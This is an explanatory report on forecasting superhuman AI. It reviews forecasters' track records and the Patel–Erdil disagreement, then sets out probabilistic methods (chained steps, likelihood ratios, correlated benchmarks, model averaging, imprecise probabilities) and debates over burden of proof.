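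Cotra was right that 24 hours was too low, since by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But a working week is near the top of the January range and doesn't confirm the March guess. METR has trouble measuring horizons this long, so the true figure could be above 100 hours. Cotra may have trusted the old trend too much and then reacted too strongly to one noisy result.

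Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on a benchmark of AI research engineering and one of advanced mathematics, and fairly close on one of computer use and one of software repair. They were 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, Cybench, which tests computer security. Among those who explained their Cybench forecasts, some had ignored the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

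*AI 2027* is the best-known recent forecast to have predicted progress too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that its measurable quantities had moved in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario would reach fully automated coding in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029, instead of both within 2027. In November, however, the AI Futures Project judged that AI's help with research was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR's estimate is right, *AI 2027* was too early about benchmarks and too late about AI's effect on research, which its authors considered more important.

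Much older forecasts predicted advances far too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress for only a few years, and during most of that time investment in AI was growing unusually fast.

### Patel, Erdil and the same evidence

Dwarkesh Patel and Ege Erdil have both followed AI closely for years, and in November 2026 they disagreed about how soon it would overtake human experts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reports a recent change of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

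Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from barely managing school contest problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel concedes Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but argues that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mostly want methods that measurably work, even if nobody knows why. Persistence and a talent for combining known ideas should therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas that were already known.

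The example is weaker than it looks because we now know which ideas were worth combining. In 2015 a researcher would have faced many other plausible combinations and would have had to run experiments to rule them out. An AI can check a proof with very little computation, but it would need experiments to check a training method.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives two opponents' estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel's introduction gives the estimate of Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, as around 20%, and in the discussion Erdil says 10% to 20% over the next three years. Erdil doubts that AI can speed up its own development that much without more computing power and data. The feedback would have to multiply AI's efficiency many times over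 before it died down, and Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak to justify high confidence. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Patel and Erdil therefore disagree mainly about whether AI systems that are good at AI research would lead to runaway progress. Neither thinks today's models are ready to replace most workers. In December 2025, Patel argued that if companies were close to an AI that learns as people do, they wouldn't need to train models separately to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still thinks this weakness in learning limits the models, but now expects automated AI research to fix it. Erdil thinks the weakness could last well into the 2030s if that research runs short of computing power.

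Both have moved towards earlier dates. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes an earlier debate in which Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform economic growth. A median of 2040 is only 14 years away, though full automation is not quite the same milestone.

### How far expert opinion should move a reader

People who expect AI to matter a great deal are more likely to study it, join a forecasting panel or publish a scenario, so the forecasters who attract attention are not a random sample of those who know about AI. A successful forecast also brings its author an audience. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, praises a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo about the years to 2026 as almost entirely right. Among other errors, the essay placed American limits on chip exports to China and AI's success at the board game Diplomacy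 two or three years too late, and it predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The record is impressive, but hundreds of people were writing about AI in 2021, so a few would have done well partly by luck, and few readers remember the others.

People who forecast the near future accurately may not be accurate about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so the most accurate forecasters did not share one view of those risks that others could adopt.

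Opinions that seem to agree often share the same source. The November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, Patel's essay and Davidson's revised estimates all rely on METR's report about Anthropic. Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten that his dates mostly follow the AI Futures Project's. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, all these forecasts are too early. A reader who has already taken METR's findings into account should give these opinions weight mainly for what they add, such as a better argument about what the findings imply.

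People inside AI companies have useful information because they see unreleased models, but they also gain from the belief that AI will soon be powerful, through their shares and their employers' ability to raise money. That is a good reason to discount a chief executive's prediction, but it doesn't explain all the early dates. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also thinks AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect them from theft, a view unlikely to help them raise money. Erdil works for one of the largest AI companies and gives a lower probability than Kokotajlo, who doesn't work for one.

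*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes where believers think AI is heading from how fast and how far they think it will go. Forecasting records support the believers much better on direction than on speed. People with no stake in AI companies repeatedly underestimated progress on tests, but *AI 2027* overestimated it in 2025.

The record is also a reason to expect AGI somewhat sooner than the spring 2026 panel did. Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to name an earlier date next year, they already have grounds to name it now. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. Its 40% for AGI by 2050 is therefore probably lower than the same experts would say today.

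However, the correction should be smaller than the errors on benchmarks suggest. Those errors were mostly in forecasts about mathematics, software and exam questions, where AI has advanced fastest. The panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupations where AI advances slowest, and forecasters have hardly any resolved predictions about those. Experts have even less of a track record on generally superhuman AI, which is a higher bar. Their record is a reason to take early dates more seriously, but it doesn't show that superhuman AI is more likely than not by 2030. Even the forecasters who have studied the question most closely disagree about whether the probability is above 50%.

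## How to combine the evidence into a probability

Putting the chance that AI will become generally superhuman at 50% states a definite credence, but people who say 50% often mean only that they have no idea. Surveys that let people answer with any number sometimes get too many 50s. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) attributes this to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to express uncertainty and not a numerical probability. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. Surveys about AI could add the same follow-up question.

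### Why ignorance does not give 50%

The usual argument for 50% relies on the principle of indifference, which is that we should consider outcomes equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them. This works for a fair die, where everyone agrees that there are six outcomes, but for AI the probability depends on how we divide the future into outcomes.

If we give every outcome the same probability, the result depends on how we divide the outcomes. If the outcomes are that AI becomes generally superhuman by 2040 or that it doesn't, each gets 50%. We could instead say that progress will stop, slow down, continue at its present pace or accelerate, which gives each outcome 25%. If AI would still become superhuman in time unless progress stopped, the chance is 75%. If only acceleration would be fast enough, it is 25%. A doubter could also split stopping into four outcomes, according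 to whether progress stops for lack of money, electricity, data or legal permission. That makes seven outcomes, so the chance of superhuman AI is only 43% even if the other three all lead to it.

Applying the principle to several questions at once can produce a contradiction. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a University of Pittsburgh teaching page, gives the example of a thing whose colour we know nothing about. We might give a 50% chance that it is red, 50% that it is black and 50% that it is blue. These add up to 150%, but the total can't exceed 100% because the thing can be only one of these colours.

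Dividing the outcomes as finely as possible doesn't help when they vary continuously. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides under 1 cm. If every volume up to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, only one in eight does. The same problem arises with AI trends. Suppose we know only that the time horizon will double every 4 to 12 months. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it is under 8 months. But the same range is also one to three doublings a year, and if every rate is equally likely, the chance is 75%.

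*Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2006) concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Someone completely ignorant would have the same attitude to an outcome as to each of its parts, but the probability of an outcome has to equal the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Norton allows equal probabilities only when we know enough to pick the right way of dividing the outcomes. So anyone who assigns 50% to superhuman AI because they have no reason to favor either answer is claiming to know something about how to divide the possible outcomes, and should say what it is.

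### Four steps to superhuman AI by 2040

A better way to reach a probability is to list the steps that have to happen and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. The example here is the claim that generally superhuman AI will exist by the end of 2040, and the probabilities are only illustrative.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Money, chips, electricity and data hold out | 0.85 | 0.85 |
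| Measured progress continues | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| It carries over to general ability | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Nobody imposes a lasting halt | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The evidence for each step is different. For instance, Lindy's rule could supply a starting figure for the second step, but it doesn't bear on the third. Sarma and colleagues likewise separate whether the current trend will continue from whether it leads to general intelligence.

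Each step is at least 80% likely, but all four together are barely more likely than not. People who find each step convincing can easily overlook this. Someone who gives the four steps probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 gets 24%, while someone who gives each of them 0.95 gets 81%. They disagree about the conclusion even though both think every step will probably succeed.

The table assumes that if present methods don't lead to general ability, nothing else will. Suppose instead that if they fail, researchers have a 30% chance of finding a new method that succeeds by 2040. The third step's probability then rises to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.86, and the product rises to 0.56.

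A list of steps also shows where people disagree. In a related dispute, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares each assigned probabilities to the same three premises about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's probabilities implied a chance of about 5%. Soares reports in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that his were about 85%, 95% and 95%, which imply 77%. The list didn't settle the dispute, but it let them argue about each premise separately.

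### Long chains and missing steps

Estimates made this way can easily be too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and concluded that he had about a 2% chance overall. The AI theorist Yudkowsky points out in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that once Trump had got through the first four, the same reasoning gave him a 25% chance of getting through the last two. Prediction markets at that point gave him 74%, and he won the nomination.

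Yudkowsky thinks the main error is to estimate later steps without really imagining that the earlier ones have succeeded. If Trump won the early contests, Silver had probably misjudged the race, and Trump's chances in the later contests were better than they had seemed. People also tend to choose middling probabilities because a figure like 95% sounds overconfident, and these errors compound over a long chain. If each step has a 90% chance and a cautious person gives it 80%, the combined estimate for four steps is 41% instead of 66%, and for ten steps it is 11% instead of 35%.

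The best-known long chain of probabilities about AI is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which multiplies ten probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, to get 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds", but believe they allowed for alternative routes and assumed at each step that the earlier ones had succeeded.

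Their result is so low partly because they required AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and was already in use on a large scale. AI can be generally superhuman without being cheap, controlling good robots or running on mass-produced chips. If we leave out the three steps for those requirements, their other seven probabilities multiply to 9%. Their estimates also date from 2023, before reasoning models existed.

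A low product isn't always a sign of bias. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere objects that the outcome may really depend on many separate things, and suggests giving some probability to each explanation. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith adds that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many conditions it depends on. According to one comment on Yudkowsky's post, top forecasters in a forecasting tournament broke questions into stages all the time. Silver's failure is a single case, chosen because it failed, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

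In the example for 2040, suppose progress has an 85% chance of continuing if money, chips, electricity and data hold out, but only a 30% chance if they run short. The overall chance that progress continues is then 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.30, or 77%. Someone who uses 0.77 for the second step counts the risk of a shortage twice and gets 47% instead of 52%. A step's probability can also fall when we assume that earlier steps have succeeded. A government that sees superhuman AI approaching has more reason to halt it, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise their estimates of the risk of regulation and war for this reason.

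Progress despite a shortage, perhaps through better algorithms, is another route to superhuman AI. Including the 30% chance of such progress raises the total from 56% to 59%.

Leaving out a condition, by contrast, makes the total too high. Whoever chose 0.85 for the first step may have assumed peace, when the main worries are electricity prices and impatient investors. If there is also a 10% chance that a war over Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, stops progress for too long, the total falls to 53%.

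| Estimate | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|
| The four steps alone | 52% |
| With a new method if the third step fails | 56% |
| And progress despite a shortage | 59% |
| And a 10% chance of a war that stops progress | 53% |

An estimate with only four steps can still be biased, because one step can contain several conditions. People who want a high number tend to merge conditions and think of extra routes, while people who want a low one tend to do the reverse. To check for this, we can estimate the chance that AI will *not* be superhuman by 2040, starting from the ways that could happen. If the two answers don't add up to 100%, at least one list is incomplete or has the wrong numbers.

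### How much one result should change a credence

Suppose someone thinks measured progress is equally likely to continue or to plateau soon. Then METR announces that the time horizon has doubled again within six months. The chance of this was perhaps 90% if progress continues and 50% if a plateau is close, because there may be room for one more doubling before the plateau.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, here 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. To update, we multiply the odds by it:

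odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Even odds are 1 to 1, so they become 1.8 to 1, and the probability of continued progress rises from 50% to 1.8/2.8, or 64%. If the doubling had not happened, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and the probability would have fallen to 17%. A failure would have been more informative than a success because it would have been more surprising. Before the announcement, there was a 70% chance of a success and a 30% chance of a failure, so the expected probability afterward was 0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 17%, or 50%. This matches the starting probability, as it should, because good forecasters expect their next revision to be zero on average.

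An impressive result may hardly change the odds. AI might have a 95% chance of producing another famous mathematical proof if its weak judgment is a temporary lag, and a 90% chance if the weakness is lasting. Seeing such a proof would then raise someone's probability that the lag is temporary from 50% to only about 51%.

Evidence about the trend also changes the credence in superhuman AI less than it changes the credence in the trend. With 50% for the second step, the trend, and the new-method figure of 0.86 for the third, the chance of superhuman AI by 2040 is 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.86 × 0.90, or 33%. Raising the credence in the trend by 14 percentage points, to 64%, raises that chance by only nine points, to 42%.

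It helps to write down the 0.9 and the 0.5 before the result arrives. If there is another doubling, believers will be tempted to say they were sure of it, and doubters will be tempted to say a plateau always allowed for it.

### Twelve benchmarks, fewer than two signals

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each new piece of evidence adds something that the earlier ones didn't. Suppose twelve benchmarks that mostly measure the same thing all show strong gains, and each gain is 1.8 times as probable if progress continues as if it doesn't. Treating the gains as independent would overstate the evidence, because it would multiply the odds by 1.8¹², or about 1,157, and take someone from 50% to 99.9%.

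In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied 96 versions of AI models that had scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean they rank the models identically. A single weighted combination of the scores accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which explains part of this, but a strong common factor remained after Zhu adjusted for release dates.

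We can turn that figure into a rough number of independent signals using the effective rank, which *BenchScope* (2026) applies to benchmarks. We square each component's share of the variation, add the squares, and divide 1 by the total. For twelve benchmarks, the result ranges from 1, when one component accounts for all the variation, to 12, when twelve components have equal shares. Here one component accounts for 79.4%, so the twelve benchmarks count as at most 1.6 signals. As a rule of thumb, their gains would then multiply the odds by 1.8 to the power of 1.6, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 72%.

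The benchmarks are not completely redundant. Zhu found that a model's score on one benchmark was slightly easier to predict from several factors than from one general score, although this depended on the statistical method. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), scores on a coding test barely correlated with scores on a general-knowledge test. Some correlations in that study come from as few as five models, so this one could be due to chance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a single capability score that predicts most benchmark results well, but it also describes a second pattern, common in Claude models, of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

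Success on an unfamiliar kind of task is stronger evidence than another success on a familiar one. If the ECI has already risen sharply, the time horizon will probably rise too, even if a plateau is close. Suppose the chance of that rise is 97% if progress continues and 90% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.08, and the credence goes from 64% to 66%. A good result in managing a hospital or settling a legal dispute would be much harder to predict from the ECI, so it could change the credence more.

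Forecasts can also overlap with other evidence. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies' forecasts and investments reinforce each other. A company that expects AGI soon spends heavily, and observers then take the spending as a sign that AGI is near. If we treat the forecast and the spending as independent evidence, we count the company's belief twice.

### Averaging over rival models

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating forecasts as independent data points to average, and recommend looking at the models of technological change behind them. We can give each model a weight, which is our credence that it is right, and average the probabilities they imply. Three rival models might look like this, again with illustrative numbers:

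| Model of progress | Superhuman AI by 2040 | Weight at first | Weight after a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps speeding up its own research | 85% | 30% | 38% |
| Limits on money and chips slow growth from about 2030 | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Present methods soon level off | 15% | 30% | 17% |

The first average is 0.30 × 85% + 0.40 × 50% + 0.30 × 15%, or 50%. Now suppose we observe a result that had a 90% chance under the first model, 80% under the second and 40% under the third. We multiply each weight by the matching chance, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%. Each model's probability stays the same, but the average rises to 57% because the models that gave the result a higher chance now have more weight.

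Ten forecasts based on one model should not get ten times the weight of a single forecast based on another. Otherwise the average would depend on which model people write about most.

We should also give some weight to the possibility that every model on the list is wrong. Sempere suggests asking whether a model is roughly correct and what the probability would be if it isn't. Someone who is 70% confident in the four-step estimate of 56%, and would otherwise say 35%, should say 0.7 × 56% + 0.3 × 35%, or about 50%.

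Choosing the 35% is difficult. Sempere thinks that unknown factors mostly delay AGI, and that the higher someone's probability is, the more these factors should move it towards 50%. This is sensible advice for someone at 95%, but it can't be a general rule. If 50% were the neutral starting point for superhuman AI both by 2040 and by 2100, there would be no chance of it arriving between those years. It is better to fall back on how similar cases have turned out, though people will disagree about which cases are similar.

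### The weight of evidence

Two people can give the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called this amount the weight of the evidence. New evidence may raise or lower a claim's probability, but it always adds weight.

One sign of weight is how easily new evidence would move a credence. Imagine two urns of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Anna has drawn nothing from the first. Ben has drawn 100 balls from the second, putting each one back, and 50 were white. By Laplace's rule, both should give a 50% chance that the next ball is white. If it is white, Anna's credence that the following ball will also be white rises to 67%, while Ben's rises only to 50.5%.

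The average of 50% from the three rival models is more like Anna's. If we learned which model was right, it would rise to 85%, stay at 50% or fall to 15%. A person whose credence could move that much should say so when giving the number, because a few years of evidence could change their mind.

Some philosophers and statisticians think that when evidence has little weight, people should use an imprecise probability, a range containing every number that the evidence doesn't rule out. Suppose someone can say only that each of the four steps has a chance between 77% and 93%. The product is then anywhere from 0.77⁴ to 0.93⁴, or about 35% to 75%. That range neither establishes nor refutes the claim that AI will more likely than not be superhuman by 2040. Its midpoint of 55% doesn't support the claim, because choosing the midpoint treats all the numbers in the range as equally good, which is the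 principle of indifference again.

We can update a range of probabilities on new evidence by updating both ends. Suppose our range for superhuman AI by 2040 is 35% to 75%, and we see a result that is 1.8 times as probable if AI will be superhuman by then as if it won't. The range becomes 49% to 84%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises it to 64% to 91%. The whole range is then above 50%, which would be enough to establish that superhuman AI by 2040 is more likely than not.

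### One number or a range

Scott Alexander defends stating probabilities as single numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose two results someone has labelled heads and tails at random. The chance of heads is 50% in all three cases, although we know much more about the first. On this view, a probability describes the balance between outcomes and not how much we know, and people can ask separately how much evidence is behind it. Alexander also cites research finding that very good forecasters are more accurate when they give precise numbers such as 23% instead of rounding to 20%.

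Alexander says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. The random labels justify 50% for the unknown process, but nobody assigned the labels "superhuman" and "not superhuman" at random, so Norton's objection still applies to this kind of claim. Alexander's better point is that nobody has zero knowledge about AI. We know about past technologies, the present trend and the limits on money and chips, and we can weigh all this without starting from indifference.

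A single probability can also make ignorance look like confidence. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* discusses two satellites that might collide. When the tracking data are very poor, each satellite could be almost anywhere, so the calculated chance of a collision is tiny. Worse data then seem to make the satellites safer. Similarly, someone who knows that superhuman AI will arrive in the 2030s, but not in which year, might be 90% confident that it won't arrive in 2035. Someone who knows only that it will arrive within a hundred years might be 99% confident of the same thing, despite knowing less. The second person could reasonably bet at 99%, but that number doesn't show how much they would learn from better information.

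Ranges have drawbacks too. Someone who starts with every number between 0 and 100% can never learn anything, because however strong the evidence is, some starting number is low enough to stay near zero. The starting range therefore has to exclude the extremes, and it is hard to explain why it should begin at exactly 35% and not 30%.

A range can also make people turn down free money. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if superhuman AI exists by 2040, another pays $100 if it doesn't, and each costs $45. Someone whose range is 35% to 75% can't say that either ticket is worth its price. If they refuse both, they miss a guaranteed profit of $10. They can avoid this by considering the tickets together, but then they have to keep track of all their bets, and someone with a single probability doesn't have to.

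A range is better than a single number for reporting what the evidence supports about superhuman AI, because it shows when the evidence doesn't settle the question. But a single number makes it easier to check a forecaster's accuracy later, by seeing whether things they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. A person can honestly give both, for instance "about 55%, but I could defend anything from 35% to 75%".

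### When someone may say "more likely than not"

Before calling superhuman AI more likely than not, a speaker has to specify the level of ability, the date, the route and whether the claim assumes that nobody halts the work. The speaker should include other routes to the same outcome and the less obvious ways to fail in the estimate, and count each piece of evidence once. The speaker should also be able to name a finding that would lower the estimate below 50%.

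Someone who uses single numbers can then say "more likely than not" at anything above 50%. But at 52%, lowering the third step in the original table from 0.80 to 0.76 reduces the total to 49% and reverses the verdict. At 56%, evidence only 1.3 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true would lower the credence to even odds, while at 80% the evidence would have to be four times as probable.

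Someone who uses a range may say "more likely than not" only if the whole range is above 50%. The range has to cover reasonable disagreements about each step, not just the speaker's own doubts. If a well-informed critic gives the third step 60% and the speaker can't show why that is wrong, the range should include the resulting probability, which is 39% if the other three steps are unchanged and there is no new method.

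Anyone who says that AI will probably not be superhuman by 2040 has to meet the same conditions for a probability below 50%, and listing things that might go wrong isn't enough. Someone whose range is 35% to 75% can still say which of the four steps they are most unsure about and what evidence would narrow the range.

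## How to argue and decide when neither side can be certain

Two careful people can weigh the same evidence and still end up on opposite sides of 50%, because nobody can prove how likely progress on measured tasks is to carry over to general ability. This uncertainty doesn't settle the argument, though people often appeal to it as if it did. We can't conclude that we needn't worry about AI just because nobody knows what it will do, or that we should expect superhuman AI just because nobody can rule it out.

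### Radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen appeals to uncertainty to answer people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) accepts that AI is a transformational technology. But he argues that nobody today can predict its effects beyond the short term, just as nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea of what they would bring. He therefore favors "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He adds that a disaster is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together, so people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about AI.

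Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, but we would not conclude that the ship was safe.

Alexander tries three ways to repair Cowen's argument. One is that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the risk must be low. But someone could instead compare AI with the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor, and conclude that the risk is close to 100%. Another is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but nothing makes those outcomes equally likely. The last is that we should assume there is no danger until someone proves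 there is. Alexander compares this to early assurances, made before anyone had studied the question, that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people.

Doubters can make the same mistake about superhuman AI if they conclude that it is improbable because each detailed story about how it arrives is improbable. Suppose there are 40 detailed stories about the years to 2040, only one of which can happen, and each has a 2.5% chance. If AI becomes generally superhuman in 22 of them, the chance of superhuman AI by 2040 is 55%.

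Cowen's argument gives us good reason to distrust detailed scenarios and very confident forecasts. Someone who puts the chance of superhuman AI at 95% and someone who puts it at 2% should both move to less extreme estimates. But the argument doesn't show whether the chance is above or below 50%, because ignorance doesn't justify any particular number.

Cowen also argues that refusing to develop AI would not keep the world as it is, because the long period without radical technological change is ending anyway. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats stopping as free of risk, and Alexander's short version of the argument leaves it out. But Cowen concludes that we should "take the plunge", partly because he thinks the good will considerably outweigh the bad. That is also a long-term prediction about a radical technology, so he can't rely on it if nobody can make such predictions.

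### From possible to likely

Being unable to rule something out isn't enough to make it likely. Nothing rules out superhuman AI arriving within ten years, and nothing rules out it not arriving, but the two can't both be more likely than not. Believers make a mistake, then, when they argue that it will probably arrive by then because nothing rules it out. Doubters make the same mistake when they go from "it isn't certain" to "it probably won't happen".

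The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, comes close to this mistake in its essay *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* MIRI accepts that no observation or theory rules out either superintelligence within a year or present methods stalling. It points out that Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, then helped achieve it two years later, while fusion power has been "twenty years away" for fifty years. Yet MIRI would be surprised if superintelligence were still more than twenty years off.

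MIRI supports its step from possible to likely with evidence. AI has mastered many tasks that researchers once cited to show that superintelligence was far away, and companies are spending tens of billions of dollars searching for better methods. Other points in the essay, such as the suggestion that AI might improve suddenly once it crosses some threshold, only make an early date harder to rule out.

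Showing that superhuman AI is likely, rather than just possible, requires an estimate of how fast progress will come. MIRI quotes a guess by its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that superintelligence needs between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer. If such innovations come at random, once every ten years on average, the chance that enough of them arrive within twenty years is 100% if none are needed, 86% if one is needed and 59% if two are needed. If those three cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 82%. It falls to 63% if the innovations come only once every twenty years on average. MIRI's confidence therefore depends on how many ideas are missing and how often such ideas come, and MIRI admits that it has no formal method for calculating a date.

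### Exponential growth as a law of history

Some writers go further and treat superhuman AI as inevitable. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace this belief back more than a century. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal production doubled and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

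The inventor Ray Kurzweil offers a more careful version. He accepts that each technology follows a sigmoid curve and levels off, but thinks a steeper curve always succeeds it, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini find similar certainty in writings by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft.

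The airspeed record is a counterexample to any such law, since it stopped rising after the ramjet. A series of sigmoids can continue for a long time, but each new one requires someone to invent a technology and someone else to fund it.

People who believe in sigmoids can be just as dogmatic. Theodore Modis, a longstanding critic of Kurzweil, claims to have fitted probably more of these curves than anyone else. In 2005 Modis fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people using it to settle at about 72%. In the United States the share has reached about 92% and is still rising. Modis had called the forecast notional, but internet use was a more favourable case for a sigmoid than AI is, because a share of the population can't exceed 100% and AI has no such obvious ceiling.

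Fisher and Severini conclude that believers in AGI have a heavy burden of proof, because they have to argue that intelligence doesn't require biology, that history will keep following its old patterns, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. To call AGI inevitable, they have to be certain of all three. This is a strong objection to the claim that AGI is inevitable, but a much weaker one to the claim that it is more likely than not. Someone who expects superhuman AI by 2040 needs the present trend to last for some number of further doublings, not forever, or something else to replace it.

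Evidence can settle more of the dispute than Fisher and Severini suggest when they describe it as mainly philosophical. Measurements can't show where progress will finally stop, but they can refute particular claims about when it will. For example, the single sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted in February 2026 implied a ceiling of a few hours for METR's time horizon, and new models exceeded that within months.

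The warning about self-fulfilling beliefs matters more for policy. A company or government that thinks AGI is inevitable has a strong reason to build it first, and if enough of them race, they help make that belief true. People who add "if nobody halts the work" to a forecast are less likely to forget that halting is an option.

### Who has to prove what

Many people first react to the claim by thinking it's too extraordinary to accept without extraordinary evidence. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had the same reaction and tried to make it precise in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his 2021 writing on AI that could automate the work of advancing science and technology. When a claim sounds too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it improbable. For instance, most start-ups don't become the next Google, so a founder who predicts this has to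 explain what is different about their company. The simple view supplies a prior, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to overcome it.

We can express this burden as a likelihood ratio. The first three rows below compare Davidson's priors for AGI, which are based on almost no information about AI progress, with Karnofsky's estimates for transformative AI, a similar milestone. The last row starts from Karnofsky's rough prior that any given century is the most important for humanity's future.

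| Claim | Prior | Karnofsky's estimate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | 1.3 |
| by 2060 | 13% | about 50% | 7 |
| by 2100 | 20% | about 67% | 8 |
| this is the most important century | 0.1% | 15% to 30% | 180 to 430 |

The first three claims need only ordinary evidence. Moving from an 8% chance by 2036 to an even chance takes evidence that is 11.5 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. Four or five independent findings, each 1.8 times as likely if the prediction is true, would be enough, though benchmarks overlap too much to provide many independent findings. The last claim needs much stronger evidence because it is about the whole future of humanity, not just what machines can do.

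Doubters have a better argument from the history of economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, while transformative AI might make the economy double every year. Karnofsky takes this as a reason to be especially sceptical that such AI will arrive by 2036. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that pattern has growth exploding between 2043 and 2065. Fisher and Severini distrust this kind of long-run curve fitting, and the projection doesn't fit the industrial revolution well. Karnofsky uses it only to show that growth has not always been steady.

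Karnofsky is also wary of rules that reject claims just because they sound wild or self-important. If some people do live in the most important century, such a rule would lead them to deny it.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the burden on people who say AI will never reach some alarming level. If they claim to understand what drives progress, he argues, they should present a model, with figures for data centres and algorithms, and explain where existing models go wrong. If they treat AI as a mystery, they should explain why they don't use Lindy's rule. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* reports that Cowen made the opposite demand on the podcast EconTalk, where he challenged Yudkowsky and others who fear AI to produce a mathematical model of the danger.

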